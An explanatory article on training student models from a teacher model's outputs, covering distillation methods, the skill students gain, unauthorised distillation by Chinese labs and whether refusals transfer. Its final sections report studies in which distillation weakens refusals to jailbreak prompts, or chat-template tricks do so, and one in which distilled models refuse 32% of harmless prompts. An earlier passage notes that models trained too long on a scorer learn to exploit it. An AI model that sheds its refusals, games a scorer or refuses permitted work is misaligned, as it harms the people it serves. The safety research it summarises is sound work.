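# Distilling frontier AI models through their outputs, and what the student inherits besides skill

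## What does it mean to train one model on another's outputs?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, to combine several specialist models into one, and sometimes to copy the abilities of a competitor's model. The student has its own parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, and may differ from the teacher in size and design, but it learns to behave like the teacher. For years distillation was an engineering convenience, but it has also become contentious because companies that sell access to frontier models, the most capable models of the day, accuse rivals of building on those models' outputs without permission.

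### From raw text to a finished model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Training starts with next-token prediction on a huge body of text. At each position, the developer's program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and may well continue a question with more questions.

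Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* divides training into pre-training (general capacities), mid-training (a field such as code or medicine) and post-training (behaviour such as following instructions). Post-training relies mostly on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on a smaller, chosen set of prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is usually a single number for a whole answer, so if the model makes a mistake in a long calculation, the score reflects the wrong result but doesn't identify the faulty step.

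Developers use teacher outputs mainly in mid-training and fine-tuning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert says a fine-tuning dataset usually has around a million prompts with high-quality answers, and he stresses how much work remains after that: more data, more filtering, then extensive reinforcement learning. Text from a teacher is less useful in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to write the attempts. A teacher can grade those attempts, but Lambert doubts that this helps much, because grading is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use for it.

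### Three routes from teacher to student

Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the tokens of an answer, and let cₙ be the prompt plus all the answer tokens before yₙ. Given cₙ, the teacher assigns each possible next token v a probability p_T(v | cₙ), and the student assigns it p_S(v | cₙ).

The simplest route uses only the teacher's text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student on them, just as if skilled people had written them. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text:

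$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_n \log p_S(y_n \mid c_n), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher}$$

A token that the student fully expected adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3.

The second route needs the teacher's probabilities. At each position the student now gets the teacher's whole distribution over possible tokens, where the text alone would show one token. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero when they agree:

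$$L_{\text{prob}} = \sum_n \sum_v p_T(v \mid c_n) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid c_n)}{p_S(v \mid c_n)}$$

Training on the teacher's text and training on its probabilities pull the student toward the same target, at least if the developer samples plainly and keeps every answer. (Most filter the answers, which changes the target.) *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the cross-entropy between teacher and student equals this KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, which the student can't affect. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. The negative log-likelihood of text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy, but it is noisier than a loss computed from the teacher's probabilities.

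Suppose a teacher model answers a certain question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" otherwise. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can read the 0.7 directly, but one who sees only text has to ask repeatedly and count. After 100 answers, the share of "yes" has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6 percentage points, so any count from 61 to 79 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 answers. Rare answers are even harder to measure. If the teacher gives some answer once in a thousand tries, about nine in ten samples of 100 will not contain it. Real datasets usually cover many prompts only once or a few times each, but errors partly cancel across similar prompts, which is probably why training on text alone works as well as it does.

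Both routes share a weakness when the training text comes from the teacher. The student is trained to continue the teacher's writing, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can lead to a situation that the teacher's answers never covered, where another mistake is more likely. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites a result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, accumulated error grows with the square of the answer's length. If the learner practises on its own attempts and an expert corrects them, the error can instead grow in proportion to length. Lambert offers this as an analogy, since the theorem's assumptions do not hold cleanly for language models.

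On-policy distillation applies that remedy. The student writes the answer and the teacher only scores it, token by token. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, in which the two models change places:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \sum_n \sum_v p_S(v \mid c_n) \log \frac{p_S(v \mid c_n)}{p_T(v \mid c_n)}, \qquad y \text{ written by the student}$$

A common shortcut is to score only the token the student wrote, using log p_T − log p_S as the reward. Suppose the student in the example still gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. Each "yes" it writes gets a reward of log(0.7/0.5), about +0.34, and each "no" gets log(0.3/0.5), about −0.51. Once the student's probability of "yes" reaches 0.7, both rewards are zero and training stops changing it.

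Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The small student treated it as an arithmetic problem and didn't account for the ice melting. The large teacher penalised the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier tokens. This fine-grained feedback can improve a model with less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

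In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the direction of the divergence is a separate choice. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tried both directions and mixtures of them in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, and found that the best one depended on the task. The choice matters most when the student is too small to match its teacher. Forward KL, the version in the second route, penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely and sometimes produces things the teacher hardly ever would. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, so it settles on a narrower range. Song and Zheng point out that reverse KL also gives the student almost no push toward a useful token it practically never writes. This is one reason to fine-tune on a teacher's text before using on-policy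 distillation, as Thinking Machines Lab did.

### What a paying customer can see

Which of these routes an outsider can use depends on what the teacher's provider returns, which always includes text and sometimes includes probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed customers how to get the log-probability of each token in an answer, along with those of up to five alternatives. Google added a similar feature to its Gemini models in 2025. Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025) presented it as a way to see why the model chose one word over another.

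The leading closed models have since come to offer less access to token probabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, a customer reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash either. Probabilities are easier to get elsewhere. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request.

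Providers also hold back the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers can request a summary of the trace but are billed for the hidden tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a second model writes the summary, most recent models omit even that by default, and customers receive the full trace only in encrypted form. Some Claude models may also refuse to spell out their reasoning in the answer. The missing traces are a bigger obstacle to distillation than the missing probabilities. Lambert thinks that fine-tuning data without the traces would be very hard to train on, and in *Lecture 7* of his course he describes two responses. One is more aggressive jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The other is a move to open-weight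 models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose traces are therefore visible.

Distillation in the strict, probability-matching sense is largely impossible through the paid interfaces of the leading closed models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in the newsletter Interconnects, says this of paid interfaces in general, which is slightly too strong because some endpoints do return some probabilities. On-policy distillation is harder still, because it needs the teacher's probability for tokens that the student wrote, whereas OpenAI's old feature covered the tokens of the model's own answer. Scoring token by token also usually requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, and models from different developers often do not. An outsider can approximate on-policy distillation using only text. Song and Zheng list methods such as asking the teacher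 to continue an answer the student began, or training a judge to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewarding the student when the judge takes its answer for the teacher's. Still, the second and third routes are mostly limited to people who hold the teacher's parameters.

Distillation differs from stealing those parameters. Someone who steals them has the teacher itself, with all its behaviours, and can run it once they have the hardware. A distiller has only the teacher's answers to the prompts they thought to send. They still need a base model, chips and a working training process, and the new model they produce resembles the teacher in some respects but not others.

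### How the word widened

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move to a model of another shape. They proposed thinking of it instead as the model's behaviour, a mapping from inputs to outputs. Their practical problem was that a large network, or the average of many networks, gave the best predictions but was too expensive to serve to many users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed such a group of models into one, and Hinton and colleagues credited them.

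Hinton and colleagues trained the small model on the large one's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. The gain comes from the probabilities assigned to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance it gives to a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information. Because these probabilities are often tiny, the researchers evened out the distribution during the student's training by raising a setting called temperature. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 with soft targets, compared with 67 for its large teacher.

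An experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" is relevant to what a student might learn from its teacher without anyone intending it. The student's training images included no 3s, yet it still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the correction of a single parameter that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

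In 2016, Kim and Rush applied the idea to models that generate text. Because summing over every possible sentence is impractical, they trained the student on one high-probability output from the teacher, which meant distillation could use text alone. After GPT-4-class models became reliable enough to write training data at scale, people again began to use the word "distillation" more loosely. Lambert now teaches it with two meanings: matching a teacher's full distribution, and training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Interconnects prefers to call the second "synthetic data", which Lambert defines as any training data that another AI model helped generate. That covers both a million reasoning traces copied from a rival and an existing dataset tidied up by a model, so saying only that a model "used distillation" tells a reader little. Here, "distillation" means training one model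 on the outputs of another, by any of the three routes.

### Ordinary and unauthorised uses

Most distillation is routine. Labs shrink their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, and some train a large model solely to generate data for its successors and never release it. Several Chinese developers now regularly use on-policy distillation in post-training. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) names Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 as examples. A large organisation can have separate teams build specialist models, for example in mathematics and code, and then use them all as teachers for one final model. Academic groups also distil models, often from open-weight teachers, and publish the datasets.

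Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and accuses three Chinese companies of using it illicitly on Claude. The word "attacks" in the title expresses criticism and doesn't refer to a special technique. Two developers could train on the same text with the same code when only one of them had permission.

Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the terms of the teacher's provider. Those terms commonly forbid using a model's outputs to build a competing model. The label does not imply that the practice is illegal or harmful, and it applies to a small research project as well as to a campaign of millions of queries. It does not apply to a company that trains on a rival's open-weight model under a licence that allows it, however much the student gains.

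## How much skill does the student gain?

How much a student gains depends mostly on what it could already do and on whether the teacher's text shows the skill step by step. In 2023, an influential study found that students copied ChatGPT's style but gained little of its ability. By 2025, small models trained on reasoning traces outscored GPT-4o at competition mathematics. Developers now use teacher data mainly to prepare a model for further training, so the data's contribution is hard to isolate.

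### From style to reasoning

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers judged roughly 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

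On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. More training data didn't help. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time and the student 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT itself on a second try. The crowd workers were not experts and had trouble spotting errors in confident, tidy answers.

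Training on narrower data worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, while training on the general conversations lowered it to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the seven-point gain probably comes from learning the answer format rather than new knowledge, since the benchmark counts exact matches and the narrow dataset taught the model to answer in a few words.

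Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a pre-training corpus. On this view, a student with a stronger base model should gain more, and two developers with equally good base models could easily copy each other's assistants.

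In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 curated samples of R1's output. These students received no reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1, three of the students and GPT-4o solved on a single attempt.

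| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

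The comparison with GPT-4o favours the student, because GPT-4o didn't write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1, which did, scored 79.2% on AIME. DeepSeek ran a fairer test on the 32-billion-parameter base model. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems, and that copy scored 47.0% on AIME. The copy that learned from R1's text scored 72.6%, and it also scored higher on the other three benchmarks, though by only seven points on GPQA.

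The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek's students started from far better base models and trained on more text, which showed every step of the work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but fell well short of it on graduate-level science, which requires knowledge as well as reasoning.

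Neither experiment is a good guide to what a student gains now. Gudibande and colleagues used base models much weaker than later ones, and they said that better data collection might change their conclusion. DeepSeek only fine-tuned its students, although its researchers expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. Developers now routinely add that stage, and often on-policy distillation too.

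### A head start for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. DeepSeek's version samples 16 answers to each problem and compares them with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When all 16 answers fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries. Only 1.6% of its groups of 16 will contain a correct answer. If its success rate were 5%, the figure would be 56%. Worked solutions from a stronger model can therefore be very useful even if the student still fails 19 times out of 20 after studying them.

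Lambert describes the use of teacher data in mid-2026 in roughly this way. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs were far ahead. A lab that wants to catch up collects prompts, gets answers from a frontier model and fine-tunes on them. It then does the usual filtering and long reinforcement learning. Lambert says the hardest part is often finding the prompts, especially ones that come with an environment the model can later practise in.

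The strongest available model often isn't the best teacher. OpenThoughts and Olmo, two projects that publish their training data, have had trouble updating their recipes to use the most capable models, and Lambert reports that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. He also writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Access to a frontier model is therefore less useful than its benchmark scores suggest, at least to a lab that hasn't worked out how to use its outputs.

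### Why the gain differs between skills

Some skills are mostly procedure, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking each step, and a reasoning trace shows the whole procedure. But factual knowledge is spread across millions of documents, and a million answers will cover only some of it. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with models that had no such teacher. To reach the same score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

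The gain also depends on the student's developer. A lab that already has good data and practice environments for coding will gain little from another model's code, while a lab with neither may improve its model a great deal in a few weeks. Nathan Lambert made this point in Interconnects in February 2026 about agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. No other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at this work, whereas mathematics already had plenty of good teacher models, so Claude's agentic outputs were unusually valuable. Lambert expected that advantage to fade within months.

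Teacher data may stay useful longest for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. DeepSeek's researchers found that a model trained too long on another model's scores learns to exploit the scorer. For tasks like writing, they relied on human-written examples and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Good examples from a stronger model could serve the same purpose more cheaply, and their quality matters more because there is less later training to make up for a poor start.

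### The dispute over Chinese models

A Reuters investigation, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reported different views of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason their models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. The two views could both be true, since one factor among several can still be the largest.

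The more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed show that the practice is common. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. But knowing that developers used these outputs doesn't tell us how good their models would have been without them.

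Lambert thinks the effect is real but shrinking. Fine-tuning supplied a much larger part of a model's final performance before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, and now much of that performance comes from training on the model's own attempts. He also argues that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two leading Chinese open-weight models of mid-2026, came out too soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it.

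Interconnects estimated from Anthropic's figures that the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build. He thought that much Claude data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he wouldn't call it crucial to the Chinese labs' abilities. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek seemed to him too few to matter.

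The argument from dates rules out only one teacher, since older Claude and GPT models had been available for much longer. The argument from reinforcement learning is also weaker than it seems, because a model may need a small set of worked solutions before it can earn any rewards. The later gains would then depend partly on that set, and there would be no clean way to divide the final score between the two stages.

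DeepSeek tested whether a model can learn to reason without a teacher by training R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1. This is strong evidence that a large model doesn't need a teacher's traces to learn to reason, but the base model's training data complicates the result. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't add any on purpose.

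DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and so couldn't have learned from reasoning models' traces. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. R1's student of the same size reached 55.5%, but it started from a newer base model, so the comparison is loose. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning alone produced no meaningful gains in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and worked only in larger ones. A teacher may therefore matter much less to a lab training a frontier-sized model than the results for small students suggest.

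Labs can also get training data from sources other than a teacher model. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts who solve problems and write out their reasoning, and a Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers gets similar material more cheaply. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, reports that China has no comparable industry. One team there tried local vendors but gave up because the quality was poor. By this account, independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of data, while labs inside Alibaba, Xiaomi or ByteDance can draw on data from the rest of the company. The author expects that ending distillation would set some labs back temporarily, since a data industry is not hard to build once there is demand.

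A lab could also replace the teacher by sampling its own model many times and keeping the correct answers, but this can take a lot of compute. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts for each usable solution, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. Chinese labs are short of chips and can't easily spare that compute, which is why Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. The substitutes make a permanent dependence on American models unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that losing access would do little harm in the first year or so.

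Epoch AI asked whether distillation could let a lab keep up with rivals that have ten times its compute. Two other ways of catching up looked unpromising, because the lab is unlikely to out-invent rivals that can run more experiments, and leaked ideas help those rivals too. Distillation favors the lab with less compute, which benefits from an expensive teacher it didn't have to train. Epoch guesses that this reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The saving could be much larger for a few narrow skills.

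Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's effect. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. These savings in data and parameters are hard to convert into savings in compute. OpenAI also has full access to its own teacher models, so its results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve with text alone.

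On this evidence, distillation has probably helped Chinese labs a good deal with particular skills, especially ones they had just begun to work on. The official's stronger claim may be right, but no public evidence supports it.

### What the lag between models can't show

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier may give some indirect evidence of distillation's effect. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and 8 points, a gap it compared to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found a longer lag for Chinese models as a group, which have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

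Later estimates vary. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of 5 points on Epoch's index on September 1, 2026, and its own analysis of the length of tasks models can complete implied a lag of about 4.4 months. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Estimates of the lag in particular skills tend to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a different set of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of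 furniture assembly. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

These figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this differs from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast. The lag also depends on the leaders' pace. A follower that is 8 points behind has a lag of four months if the frontier gains two points a month, but only two months if it gains four. Because labs release models every few months, one launch can suddenly change the lag.

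The choice of tests also affects the results. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of all periods, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was designed. In Interconnects' view, Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

Even a perfect measure of the lag wouldn't isolate the effect of distillation. Open-weight developers could stay four months behind because they depend heavily on closed models and need time to learn from each new one. The lag could also be steady if they learned nothing from closed models but had less compute by a steady margin. Epoch AI leans toward the second explanation and guesses that the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has.

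GLM-5.3 is well documented, but it's still unclear how much of its improvement, if any, came from a teacher model. Its developer, Z.ai, said in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. This rules out a better base model as the cause, but post-training can include both a teacher's data and reinforcement learning, and Z.ai's statement doesn't separate their effects.

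Measuring the effect would take at least two training runs with the same base model, prompts, filtering, reinforcement learning and total budget. In one run, the first worked solutions would come from a teacher. In the other, the developer would spend the same money on human experts or on sampling its own model. Let S_T(C) be the first model's score after it has used an amount of compute C, and S_0(C) the second's. The gain from the teacher at that point is

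$$\Delta(C) = S_T(C) - S_0(C)$$

The developer could also compare how much compute each run needs to reach the same score, the saving Epoch tried to estimate. It would have to take these measurements at several points during reinforcement learning, because an early advantage might shrink or grow. The tests would have to be ones that neither model had practised on. A third run with an open-weight teacher would show how much the closed models in particular contribute, which matters most to anyone hoping to slow a competitor by cutting off access to them.

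DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model comes closest. It held the base model fixed, but it compared distillation alone with reinforcement learning alone and left out the combination of the two that developers now use. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning traces, whereas the developers of the leading closed models withhold such traces from customers.

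## Do refusals carry over?

Developers who distil a rival's model want its skills, but the teacher also refuses requests that its developer trained it not to fulfil, such as one for help with identity theft. Refusals are text, so a student can learn them in the same way as proofs or programs. It can't learn them directly from data that contains only harmless tasks, because the teacher never refuses in those examples. The student may also have learned to refuse before distillation began, and further training can weaken that habit. Nearly all the experiments so far used students that already refused, which makes it hard to tell whether a student failed to learn the teacher's refusals or lost its own.

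### Training on the teacher's refusals

The obvious way to make a student refuse is to train it on a safer model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this as a defence against jailbreaks in languages other than English, where safety training tends to be weaker. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three small open-weight models on the answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got an unsafe answer from each student. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1%.

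| Student | Before distillation | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safer model's answers made the students less safe, although the change in Llama was small and not statistically significant. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

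The last column suggests one reason. Another model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe but discuss the dangerous subject, for instance by steering a roleplay away from harm. A student that copies boundary answers probably learns to engage with harmful prompts without learning where to stop. When the researchers left these answers out, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's decline shrank by more than half. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data.

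Boundary answers can't be the only cause, because the students also got worse at school maths. Their scores on one set of problems fell by roughly 4 to 9 points, with or without the boundary answers. Training on one narrow kind of text can overwrite other things a model has learned, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues think this forgetting did the most damage. Qwen's results in Swahili have a different cause. Before distillation, 87% of its answers were nonsensical or irrelevant, and the judge didn't count those as unsafe. Training made Qwen more fluent, and some of the newly coherent answers were harmful.

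These students saw only o1-mini's final answers, since OpenAI hides its reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, gave students the reasoning too. They gave seven open-weight reasoning models a written safety policy and had them work through harmful and harmless prompts. They then filtered the results for safety and fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reasoning traces and answers. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students, and the differences persisted after reinforcement learning. Weak teachers could also greatly reduce a student's general ability, as when a 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on maths and general knowledge after training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces.

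Distillation seems to have made the students more likely to refuse without removing their older tendency to comply. When a student gave an unsafe answer, further attempts at the same prompt were often safe. The unsafe answers also resembled what the student's starting model would have written. Pathmanathan and Huang cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks by sampling eight answers and picking the one whose internal representation was least like the starting model's, but this reduced general ability somewhat.

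Distillation can also make a student refuse harmless requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of benign prompts in an ethics test, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. A single refusal rate would hide how the results varied by task. The distilled models leaked less private information, but they seldom declined questions about events after their training data ended.

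### Training on harmless tasks

Most distillation data contains nothing dangerous, but a student trained on it can still lose refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models into smaller ones of the same family, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Both the teachers and the students had already had safety training. The loss gave equal weight to the dataset's reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities.

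The researchers also trained some students on text that included the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and others on the same text without it. They then gave all the students harmful requests in the usual chat format. The table gives the percentage of requests each student fulfilled on whichever of four benchmarks showed the largest rise for that student.

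| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled without template | Distilled with template | Fine-tuned with template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion (HarmBench) | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion (SORRY-Bench) | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion (HarmBench) | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

On the other benchmarks, distillation with the template raised harmful compliance by about 1.5 to 8 points.

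Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone damaged refusals in Gemma and Qwen as much as distillation did. In those two models, the cause is further training on harmless chats, regardless of who wrote the answers. Only Llama did clearly worse with distillation than with the reference answers.

Budathoki and colleagues suspect that the chat markers help prompt a model to refuse, and that training on chats that all end in helpful answers weakens this association. Their measurements of the models' internal activations support this. In the original Gemma student, one direction in those activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. After distillation without the template, the direction had hardly changed (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.99, where 1 means identical). After distillation with the template, the similarity was only 0.53.

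They attribute the damage mainly to the student's template, but their figures don't fully support this. When only the teacher or only the student used the template, harmful compliance rose by at most 2.3 points. The large rises came when both saw text in the same format, including, for Llama, when neither used the template. It is unclear why a mismatch would protect the student.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the template and deploying with it. This protects less than it appears to, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the template out. When tested without the template, the Gemma student trained this way fulfilled 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The Qwen student's figure rose from 44.9% to 57.7%.

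### The models distilled from R1

DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into six other models and released them. Late in R1's own reinforcement learning, a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts scored its answers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that DeepSeek documents no such training for the students. Any tendency to refuse came from the text R1 generated or from the models the students started as.

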